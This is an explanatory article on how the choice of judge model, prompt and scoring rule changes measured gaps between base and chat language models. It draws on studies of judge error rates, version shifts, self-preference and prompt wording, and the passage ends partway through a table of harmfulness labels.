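# How the choice of judge model and judging prompt changes comparisons of base and chat language models

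## How a judge model compares a base model with a chat model

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, they train the base model further to answer users as an assistant, which produces a chat model. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example instructions and answers. Developers may then use one or both of preference optimisation, which makes the kind of answer that raters prefer more probable, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.

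To estimate how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from post-training, researchers put the same questions to a base model and the chat model trained from it, then compare the answers. Open-ended questions have no answer key, and human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a third language model as the judge. The estimate then depends partly on the choice of judge, the judging prompt, and how the researchers average the judgments.

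### Why the difference counts as post-training's contribution

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) write the base model as f(x; θ) and the chat model as g(x; β), where x is the input text and post-training turns the weights θ into β. The two models share their pretraining, so subtracting the base model's result from the chat model's should remove the effect of pretraining and leave the effect of post-training.

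In the same paper, Lin and colleagues compared the base and chat models without a judge. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 questions, then checked how highly the base version ranked each token the chat version had chosen. The base version ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Most of the disagreements were over stylistic tokens such as greetings, list openers and disclaimers, and they concluded that the knowledge in the answers comes mainly from pretraining. But the test favors the base version, because at every position it had the chat version's answer so far as context. On its own, it might never have begun that answer.

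A judge model scores the answers that each model writes, and it can rate a chat model far above its base model even when the two have similar scores on a knowledge test. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared the base model LLaMA-7B with Vicuna-7B, which they had fine-tuned from it on user conversations. A version of Vicuna trained on only 3,000 conversations scored 37.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 35.2 for the base model. With GPT-4 as judge, its open-ended answers scored 5.95 out of 10, against 2.74 for the base model. MMLU scores also reflect post-training to some extent, since the version trained on all the conversations reached 47.1. Its judged score was 6.00, almost the same as that of the version trained on 3,000.

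### From questions to an average

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs the usual procedure for both base and chat models. The software loads the questions, collects an answer from each model, sends the answers to the judge, turns the judge's output into a number and averages the numbers, and each of these steps requires a decision about how to do it.

The choice of questions also affects the measured gap between two models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a benchmark drawn from 200,000 prompts on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo rate prompts for seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500. In three pairs of chat models, the gap in win rates widened as the prompts'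 ratings rose.

Next, each model needs a prompt. A chat model comes with a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model has no template and often doesn't answer a bare question. Lin and colleagues report that base models may instead repeat the question, invent further questions, add background, or give incoherent or unhelpful answers. Researchers therefore wrap the question in a text format with headings for question and answer, or put a few worked examples before it (three good ones can be enough). A base model's score depends on both the model and the format, so a poor format makes the effect of post-training look larger than it is.

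Generation settings can differ as well. *NorEval* (2025), a Norwegian benchmark that covers several base-chat pairs, took the most probable token at each step from base models but used the developers' recommended settings and templates for chat models. Each kind of model then runs roughly as intended, but the difference between them includes the effect of the settings. *NorEval* compares its base-chat pairs with automatic metrics and uses its LLM judge only for chat models. A base model may also keep writing after a good answer, and the surplus text would go to the judge too. Lin and colleagues use markers in their format partly to help a base model end its answer.

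The judge can then either score one answer, which is called single-answer grading, or compare two answers to the same question and name the better one or declare a tie, which is called pairwise grading. The standard example of single-answer grading is MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced. It has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. The judge is prompted to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then rate the answer from 1 to 10.

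AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use pairwise grading against a fixed opponent. This opponent is a strong chat model that papers often call the "baseline", and it is unrelated to the base model. AlpacaEval's judge outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the opponent's (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). Arena-Hard's judge first writes its own answer to the question, then picks one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It does this twice per question, with the answers in swapped places, to counter position bias (a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears).

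| Benchmark | Questions | Original judge | Fixed opponent | What the judge outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | GPT-4 | none | rating from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | probability of preferring the tested model |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | one of five verdicts, in both orders |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | one of five verdicts |

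Evaluators also choose the opponent that both models are compared against. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as the opponent under five judges. If the opponent is much too strong, both tested models lose nearly every comparison, which leaves little room for a difference between them. The gap narrows this way in Lushtaku and colleagues' results, although not for a base-chat pair. SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, two small open models, had win rates of 28% and 9% on AlpacaEval but 4% and 2% on Arena-Hard v2.0. Arena-Hard's harder questions probably account for some of the narrowing.

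A program must then extract the verdict from the judge's text, but some outputs break the required format. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, an early Claude model broke it in 1.2% to 3.8% of cases, depending on the prompt, and GPT-4 never did. *NorEval* skips a pair of answers when the judge breaks the format, though it never had to. Skipping pairs could distort a comparison of base and chat models if the broken verdicts came from rambling base-model answers.

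Even a well-formed verdict can become more than one number. Lushtaku and colleagues ask the judge to score both answers from 0 to 10 and convert the scores into a preference with the formula

P(B is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 · (score of B − score of A))).

Scores of 10 and 1 give a preference of about 0.94 for the higher-scored answer, and scores of 10 and 9 give about 0.57. Recording only the winner would give 1 in both cases.

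The method of averaging verdicts can decide which model wins. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if an answer wins in both orders, and record a tie if the two verdicts conflict. Li and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to predict how often one beats the other. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier rule, in which a win earns 10 points, a tie 5 and a loss 0, and a significant win or loss counts three times. Suppose that a chat model beats its base model narrowly on six questions and loses badly on four. A plain count gives it 60% of the comparisons. The triple-weight rule gives it six wins and twelve losses, an average of 3.3 points out of 10, so the base model is ahead.

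Some benchmarks also correct the average for style. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that estimates what AlpacaEval's win rate would be if both answers had the same length. When they tested it by asking GPT-4 Turbo for terse or detailed answers, the uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the corrected rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The test used chat models. Base and chat models may also differ in answer length, and a researcher comparing them has to decide whether length is part of the effect under study.

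The judge configuration consists of the judge model and its version, the prompt, the grading format, the scale, the answer order and the rule for combining verdicts. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) searched a space of 4,480 configurations, made up of 80 prompts, seven judge models, four temperatures (the setting for randomness in the judge's output) and a choice of one or both answer orders.

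### Mean score, win rate and chat advantage

Write c for the judge configuration. With single-answer grading, the score of model m is the mean of its ratings r over n answers:

S(m; c) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

On MT-Bench n is 160, because the judge rates both turns of each question. With pairwise grading the usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that model A wins against model B, with a tie as half a win:

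W(A, B; c) = (wins of A + ½ · ties) / n

*SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference optimisation, counts ties this way on Arena-Hard. *NorEval* uses the same values of 1, ½ and 0 and averages over both answer orders. AlpacaEval averages the judge's probabilities instead of counting whole wins. Dubois and colleagues point out that any such measure should give a model a win rate of 50% against itself, and that W(A, B; c) and W(B, A; c) should add up to 100%.

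The chat advantage is the chat model's score minus the base model's score under one configuration:

Δ(c) = S(chat; c) − S(base; c)

It is negative when the base model is ahead. Zheng and colleagues' results for the 13B models, 6.39 for Vicuna and 2.61 for LLaMA, give a chat advantage of 3.78 points with GPT-4 as judge and the MT-Bench prompt. If both models face the same fixed opponent, their win rates take the place of S. If they face each other, the formula becomes

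Δ(c) = W(chat, base; c) − W(base, chat; c) = 2 · W(chat, base; c) − 1.

A chat model with 80 wins, 10 ties and 10 losses against its base model has a win rate of 0.85 and a chat advantage of 0.70. The 0.70 and the 3.78 rating points are on different scales, so comparing them does not show which pair of models is further apart.

The advantage, Δ(c), depends on c, the choice of judge and prompt. A paper that reports a single effect of post-training, measured with one judge and one prompt, gives Δ for only one value of c.

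### Three effects of a changed configuration

Changing the judge or the prompt can affect a pair of scores in three ways. In these invented ratings out of 10, the two models' answers stay the same and only the judge or prompt changes.

| Configuration | Base model | Chat model | Chat advantage | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 | |
| Stricter or milder overall | 5.5 | 7.5 | +2.0 | both scores shift together |
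| Smaller gap | 5.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 | the chat advantage changes size |
| Other winner | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 | the ranking reverses |

When both scores rise by 1.5 points, the chat model's advantage stays the same, so claims about post-training are unaffected. Only a change in the size of that advantage or a ranking reversal (a change of configuration that switches which model scores higher) affects such claims. A smaller advantage weakens the claim that post-training helped a great deal, and a reversal contradicts the claim that it helped at all.

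A shift shared by both models still distorts the comparison when someone mixes scores from different configurations. Taking the base model's 4.0 from the original configuration and the chat model's 7.5 from the milder one gives the chat model an advantage of 3.5, which neither configuration produced. This can easily happen with published scores, because companies update and withdraw the models used as judges. Lushtaku and colleagues note that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, the original judge of Arena-Hard's multilingual version, and they warn against comparing their own scores with the published leaderboards.

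A lenient judge errs more often by accepting wrong or poor answers than by rejecting good ones, and this can have any of the three effects. If the judge overrates both models' bad answers equally, the scores shift together. If the base model gives more of the bad answers, it gains more from the leniency and the chat model's advantage shrinks. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare a base model, LLaMA-13B, with a chat model, Vicuna-13B, on ten mathematics questions, judging each pair of answers in both orders. Under the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgments.

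Many judges give somewhat different outputs when the same configuration is run twice, so some verdicts would change even if the configuration didn't. The share of verdicts that change between two such runs is the test-retest disagreement. If 7% of verdicts change when the same prompt is run twice, a researcher who finds that 8% change with a new prompt has learned little about the new prompt's effect.

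Kendall's tau is a common measure of how closely two rankings of three or more models agree. It is the number of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Li and colleagues report a tau of 0.80 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena for 20 chat models, which means that, if there are no ties, the rankings agree on 171 of the 190 pairs.

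## Changing the judge model

The most direct way to test a judge is to change only the judge model and keep the answers and prompt the same. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) did this in *Judging the Judges* with four pairs of base and chat models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B.

### Four base-chat pairs under eleven judges

Thakur and colleagues drew 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with short reference answers. They put five worked examples before each question and also told the chat models to answer in a few words. Each of eleven judge models received a question, its reference answers and one model's answer, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers also graded the same answers with two string-matching rules. "Exact match" accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference, ignoring capitalization, and "contains"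 accepts any answer that includes a reference.

Human annotators also labelled every answer. In a check on 1,200 answers, individual annotators agreed with the majority of three 98.5% of the time. Because the labels depend so little on personal taste, most of the differences between judges must come from judge errors.

The base models came out ahead. The table gives the chat advantage in percentage points.

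| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | −6.5 | −16.25 | −11.5 | −11.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −6.0 | −12.5 | −9.5 | −13.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | −7.25 | −11.5 | −10.75 | −11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −6.5 | −9.5 | −11.0 | −11.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.0 | −4.5 | −8.0 | −14.75 |
| Llama 2 13B | −5.0 | −12.75 | −9.0 | −7.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | −3.75 | −5.75 | −9.0 | −7.5 |
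| Mistral 7B | −3.5 | −6.0 | −8.0 | −8.25 |
| JudgeLM 7B | −5.75 | −29.75 | −3.5 | −6.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | −2.75 | −0.5 | −6.25 | −5.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | −14.5 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| Gemma 2B | −21.25 | −46.0 | −22.75 | −28.25 |
| Contains | −11.75 | −13.75 | −8.5 | −13.25 |
| Exact match | −22.75 | −55.75 | −27.5 | −39.25 |

No judge scored a chat model higher than its own base model. The closest result was a tie from the Llama 2 7B judge, which accepted 80.5% of the answers from both 7B models. The size of the gap varies widely between judges. For the Llama 2 13B pair, it ranges from half a point (two questions out of 400) to 46 points. A researcher using the Llama 3 8B judge would conclude that post-training made no difference to the 13B model, while one using Gemma 2B would conclude that it halved the model's score.

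The paper reports some of these scores twice, and three of them differ between the two places. Its second table lists the Llama 2 13B base model at 75.0% under GPT-4 Turbo instead of 71.5%, which would make the chat advantage −16.0, almost the same as the human figure. The other two discrepancies are a point or less, and none of the three changes the sign of a chat advantage.

Sampling error is small compared with the spread between judges. On the Llama 2 70B pair, only the base model was right on almost 14% of the questions, and only the chat model was right on 2.5%. Those shares imply a standard error of about 2 points for the gap, so the human result of −11.5 points is several standard errors below zero.

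Thakur and colleagues suggested that the chat models might have done worse because the prompt format suited base models better or because post-training had removed some knowledge. They sorted the errors of the Llama 2 70B base and chat models by type. Most types were about equally common in both models, but the chat model more often named a plausible but wrong person or thing. When asked which British artist made "The First Real Target", the base model correctly answered Peter Blake, while the chat model answered Patrick Caulfield. They take this difference in errors as evidence that the chat model lost some knowledge, though an ill-fitting prompt could also produce wrong names.

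These negative figures are compatible with Vicuna's large positive chat advantage on MT-Bench, because judges grading a quiz question against a reference answer give credit for the right name but not for a helpful explanation. The TriviaQA results do show that judges don't always put chat models ahead.

Rankings across model sizes were less stable than the order within each pair. The Llama 2 13B base model scored half a point higher than the Llama 2 70B chat model under human labels. JudgeLM, a 7B model fine-tuned for judging, scored the chat model 5 points higher, while Gemma 2B scored the base model 18.5 points higher.

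A judge can also rank models well while grading individual answers badly. Across all nine tested models (the four pairs and GPT-4 Turbo), the rankings from Mistral 7B and GPT-4 Turbo as judges each had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. On individual answers, Mistral's chance-corrected agreement with humans was only 0.66, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4 Turbo. The "contains" rule, which uses no language model, had the highest correlation with the human ranking, at 0.99.

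### How a judge's errors change the gap

Some of this spread follows from simple arithmetic. Let t be the share of a model's answers that are really correct. A judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The score that the judge reports is

observed score = t · sensitivity + (1 − t) · (1 − specificity).

Suppose that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' answers. Subtracting the base model's score from the chat model's then cancels everything that doesn't depend on t, which leaves

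observed gap = true gap · (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for both models multiplies the gap between them by 0.8, so a true gap of 10 points looks like 8. When the error rates are the same for both models, this factor never exceeds 1, so the judge can't make the gap larger. It reverses the gap only if it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

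Unequal errors have no such limits. Take a chat model and a base model that are both right 60% of the time. The judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on the chat model's answers, but 75% and 95% on the base model's, perhaps because it misses correct answers inside rambling text. The observed scores are

chat: 0.60 · 0.90 + 0.40 · 0.10 = 0.58

base: 0.60 · 0.75 + 0.40 · 0.05 = 0.47.

The judge gave the chat model a score 11 points higher than the base model's, even though the two models were equally accurate. The base model would have to be right about 76% of the time to match the chat model's score. If its accuracy were between 60% and 76%, it would be more accurate than the chat model but still score lower.

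Thakur and colleagues' data can be used to check which case applies. They model each judge as giving the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise accepting the answer with probability P₊, whether or not the answer is right. Sensitivity is then P_c + (1 − P_c) · P₊, and specificity is P_c + (1 − P_c) · (1 − P₊). These add up to 1 + P_c, so if a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both language models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by P_c. The estimates for GPT-4 Turbo, P_c = 0.87 and P₊ = 0.69, imply a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 91%. The estimates for Gemma 2B imply 92% and 46%, so it accepted more than half of all wrong answers.

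Multiplying the human gap by P_c gives the gap that each judge should report if its errors were equal.

| Judge | P_c | Llama 2 70B: predicted | Llama 2 70B: observed | Llama 2 13B: predicted | Llama 2 13B: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | −10.0 | −9.5 | −14.1 | −12.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | −10.0 | −10.75 | −14.1 | −11.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | −8.1 | −8.0 | −11.4 | −6.0 |
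| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | −7.2 | −6.25 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | −7.2 | −1.25 | −10.2 | −14.5 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | −7.8 | −3.5 | −11.1 | −29.75 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.38 | −4.4 | −22.75 | −6.2 | −46.0 |

The prediction is within 1.5 points for eight of the eleven judges on the Llama 2 70B pair, but only for the Llama 2 13B judge on the 13B pair.

The form of the answers probably explains the difference. Only one of the 13B chat model's 400 answers matched a reference answer exactly, but 46.25% contained one, so the model almost never followed the examples in giving only a name. The judges treated the extra text very differently. Gemma 2B accepted 41% of the model's answers and Llama 3 8B accepted 82.75%, while humans accepted 56.5%.

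Those two judges favored different models. Gemma 2B scored the 13B base model 14 points higher than human judges did and the chat model 15.5 points lower. Llama 3 8B overrated both models, but the chat model by much more. To reach its scores, it must have accepted at least 60% of the chat model's wrong answers and at least 39% of the base model's, even if it accepted every correct answer.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of mistake. In a sample of answers from the smallest Llama 2 base model, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave part of the answer, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI". Such a judge would overrate a model whose mistakes are mostly partial answers more than one whose mistakes are mostly wrong names. The 70B chat model's extra mistakes were wrong names, which may be why the strongest judges found nearly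 the same gap between the 70B base and chat models as human judges did.

Thakur and colleagues also gave the judges useless answers. Some judges, notably Llama 2 70B, accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as correct for a significant number of questions. A base model that drifts away from the question could benefit from this kind of error.

### Newer judges make fewer errors, of different kinds

The judges in that study are now old, and most were small. Newer models grade short factual answers well when they have a correct reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B graded between 92.0% and 99.2% of the answers correctly, depending on the dataset. The paper's main experiment swaps in a different reference to test whether judges follow it when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

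*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten recent reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The judges saw the verified answers and checked 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Each judge used three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, for 60 configurations. The judges' accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3% and averaged 96.5%.

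These accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the configurations agreed on it. They decided only the remaining 47 answers by hand. On those 47, two configurations that differed only in the judge model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

Judges of similar accuracy made different kinds of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances. Changing the judge model changed this share by 23.2 points on average and up to 56.1. On the 124 answers where agreement was high but not complete, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. The researchers suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may favour answers from another Google model.

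A large change in leniency can still have a small effect on scores. A judge's score for a model equals the true score, plus the wrong answers the judge accepts, minus the right answers it rejects. If the judge errs on 3.5% of answers, a 56.1-point rise in leniency adds about 4 points to the score. If it errs in the same way on both models, both scores rise equally and the chat advantage doesn't change. In the worst case, every error favours one model and hurts the other, which shifts the advantage by 7 points. That is enough to eliminate Llama 2 7B's human-labelled gap of 6.5 points, but not the gaps of 11 points or more in the other three pairs. The calculation assumes that judges are as accurate on base-model answers as on Gemini's, which this experiment did not test.

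Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, on scales that they converted to a range of 1 to 7. Changing the judge model alone shifted the average rating by up to 0.39 points for sentiment and 0.53 for toxicity. They call the judge model the main source of variation in both tasks, although for toxicity the choice of scale had a larger average effect (0.19 points, against 0.15 for the judge model). Averaging the ratings of three different models cut the deviation from human ratings by more than a third.

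How well a judge performs also depends on the questions. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the verdicts of 21 judges with existing labels on three benchmarks. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the judges all scored between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

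Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth as a judge on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o fell from eighth to eighteenth. Some of these differences in rank mean little, since neighbouring judges on MT-Bench were only 0.006 apart on average. But the gaps on JudgeBench are large, so a good result on MT-Bench is weak evidence that a judge can tell whether a base or chat model's answer is factually correct. Repeatable verdicts don't make a judge reliable either. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues ran them again, yet both had a strong position bias.

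### Replacing a judge with its next version

Even researchers who stay with one family of judge models face a new judge whenever the developer releases a new version. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common expectation that newer judges are stricter. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt.

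The "separation" column gives the distance, in standard deviations, between the average scores of 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals. The other columns come from sets of 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

| Replacement | Change in average score | Kendall's tau, old against new | Share of top 30% replaced | Separation, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B to 3.6 27B | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 1.88 to 3.17 |
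| Gemma 3 27B to 4 31B | 0.11 SD stricter (could be zero) | 0.51 | 39% | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 0.73 to 0.24 |

Contrary to this expectation, Qwen clearly became more lenient. The new version of Mistral had a worse problem, which its average score does not show. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote explanations specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects instead of giving a score, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It could assess the proposals but failed to turn its assessments into scores. On a set of 48 code reviews, the same version's scores did separate good work from bad.

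Zhang and Yang describe a judge version v with the formula

score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b),

where z(x) is the judge's assessment of item x on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight on each criterion, b is an offset and g is an increasing function that converts the total into a score. A new version can change w, b or g.

In a base-chat comparison, a change in b raises or lowers both models' scores together. This can change the size of the chat advantage if g is curved, but not the order of any two answers. A change in w can reverse the order. For example, if the new version puts more weight on clear presentation and less on accuracy, a polished chat answer can overtake a correct but untidy base answer. If g becomes nearly flat, as with Mistral, almost all answers get the same score and the chat advantage shrinks towards zero.

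If b changes, a researcher can correct for it by adjusting the old scores, but if w changes, the new judge has to score everything again. In Zhang and Yang's data, a single conversion from old scores to new removed less than 8% of the item-by-item differences. They recommend making about 200 test calls on known items before replacing a judge. Their items were proposals, so the likely size of the effect on base-chat pairs is still unknown. Some of the turnover in the top 30% is also ordinary test-retest noise.

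Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether upgrading a judge makes it more accurate. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7B to 32B, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of labelled judgments. Only two of the 18 comparisons between consecutive judges showed a statistically reliable gain, and both were between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B. Accuracy rose from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of adversarial answer pairs, and also rose on votes from Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points.

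Two equally accurate judges can still produce different results when comparing a base model with a chat model. Both may be right 85% of the time, but one may make more of its errors on the base model's answers and the other on the chat model's.

Yang and colleagues also found that running the same judge several times barely helps. With Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar, a majority vote over five runs raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the runs mostly repeated the same errors. Votes among different judge models were also less accurate than they would have been if the models' errors were independent. Averaging can still help, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff's three-model result suggests, but a panel of five judges provides much less information than five independent graders would.

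### Where judges agree on the winner

The evidence for agreement is stronger on open-ended questions. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 expert votes on MT-Bench answers and with votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues also report that people often prefer other answers to those of the base LLaMA models on open-ended questions, which is consistent with GPT-4's low scores for these models.

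They then plotted the win rates of six models under several judges and under humans. The judges differed from humans mainly in rating their own answers. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged itself than when humans judged it, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, so the researchers did not conclude that judges prefer their own writing. A bias of 10% or 25% could decide a comparison between two good chat models. It is less likely to reverse a gap as wide as the one between LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, unless the judge is one of the models being compared.

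Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) provide a second case, with chat models only, in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on different sets of instructions and found that the 1,000 examples with the longest answers in Alpaca, a set of 52,000, worked best. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model won 46.3% of its comparisons against a model trained on LIMA, a hand-picked set of 1,000 examples, and lost 28.3%. When they repeated the evaluation with Google's PaLM 2 as judge, the same model again won more often than it lost.

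Two judges could agree because both favor long answers. Zhao and colleagues argue against this explanation because the LIMA model's answers were about as long as their own model's. They also had human raters, who were told to ignore length, compare their model with one trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. The raters chose Zhao and colleagues' model in 71% of 425 comparisons. The judges' agreement therefore seems to reflect a real difference between two ways of post-training the same base model, but it doesn't measure how far either model has moved from the base.

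### Whether post-trained judges favour post-trained writing

Most judges are chat models, so they may all share a bias that swapping one for another would not reveal. Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also makes the model rate predictable writing more highly, chat-model judges would tend to overrate chat models.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this with two families of 7B models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Every checkpoint, from the base model to the final chat model, wrote short stories and then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. The researchers gave each judge an unfinished sentence about which response was better and measured the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word, so that base models could judge too.

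They measured predictability by the average surprise per token, which is higher when a language model assigns lower probabilities to the story's tokens. The chat checkpoints' stories were more predictable than the base model's. Measured with a model from the other family, their average surprise was 7% to 9% lower for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr.

The judging changed much less. For each judge, Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how much a difference in surprise affected its choice, with story length held fixed. A negative figure means a preference for the predictable story. From the base model to the final one, the figure fell from −0.057 to −0.069 for OLMo-2 and rose from +0.024 to +0.076 for Zephyr. The data are consistent with a shift of at most about 5 percentage points towards the predictable story in the pairs that differ most.

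This is some reassurance about predictability, but it doesn't answer the wider question. Each pair compared stories from two different training stages, so the study could not separate a preference for less predictable writing from a preference for later-stage writing. When the researchers added training stage to their analysis, several of the estimates changed sign. They also tried to produce equally good stories that differed only in predictability, but too many of the less predictable ones stopped making sense. No judge read stories from its own model family, so the study did not test whether a chat model favours stories by closely related models.

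Other tendencies changed more. When judges were asked which story was better, Zephyr's preference for longer stories more than doubled between the base and final checkpoints, while the OLMo-2 judges' preference for shorter ones grew stronger. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in their 21 larger judges, so length bias may be specific to small models. In a base-chat comparison, a small judge's length preference could be mistaken for an effect of post-training.

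None of the checkpoints could reliably detect when a story answered the wrong prompt. They chose correctly between a story written for the prompt and one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. A judge with this weakness would often fail to detect when a base model's response is off-topic.

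## Changing the wording and criteria of the judging prompt

Researchers can keep the same judge model but change its prompt. They can reword the request, change the criteria for judging responses, or ask for a different output, such as only a verdict instead of reasoning followed by a verdict.

### How an instruction can move a verdict

Rewording a judging prompt can change verdicts because most prompts leave the judge to decide how good an answer has to be, and a new phrase can shift that threshold. In one prompt from *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), the judge must decide whether a response is "understandable". In the prompt paired with it, the judge must decide whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy response that a reader can work out passes the first test but might fail the second. Only verdicts on answers near the threshold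 change, so rewording matters most for a model that gives many borderline answers.

Changing the criteria changes what counts as a better answer, so it can reverse the judge's ranking of a correct but untidy answer and a polished one that contains a mistake. A new version of the judge model can do the same if it weighs accuracy and presentation differently. But when the criteria change, neither verdict is an error, because the researcher has asked two different questions.

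The output that the prompt requires affects how the judge reaches its verdict. A judge that has to reason first may find a mistake it would otherwise miss, but it may also reason differently on each run and reach a different verdict. A judge that gives only a label has less opportunity to do either, and it may declare ties more often.

### Twelve versions of a safety prompt

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested 12 judging prompts on HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful or otherwise prohibited content. Six chat models answered each request once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every answer harmful or not harmful under each judging prompt. All 12 prompts defined a harmful answer as one with specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour.

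Zhang wrote 12 judging prompts. Half had the judge check an answer claim by claim, and the other half had it assess the answer as a whole. Half gave the judge an expert persona, and the other half were neutral. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge labelled harmful.

| Prompt | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
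|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, persona, 1 | 15.3 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Claims, persona, 2 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Claims, persona, 3 | 33.3 | 21.1 | 18.7 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
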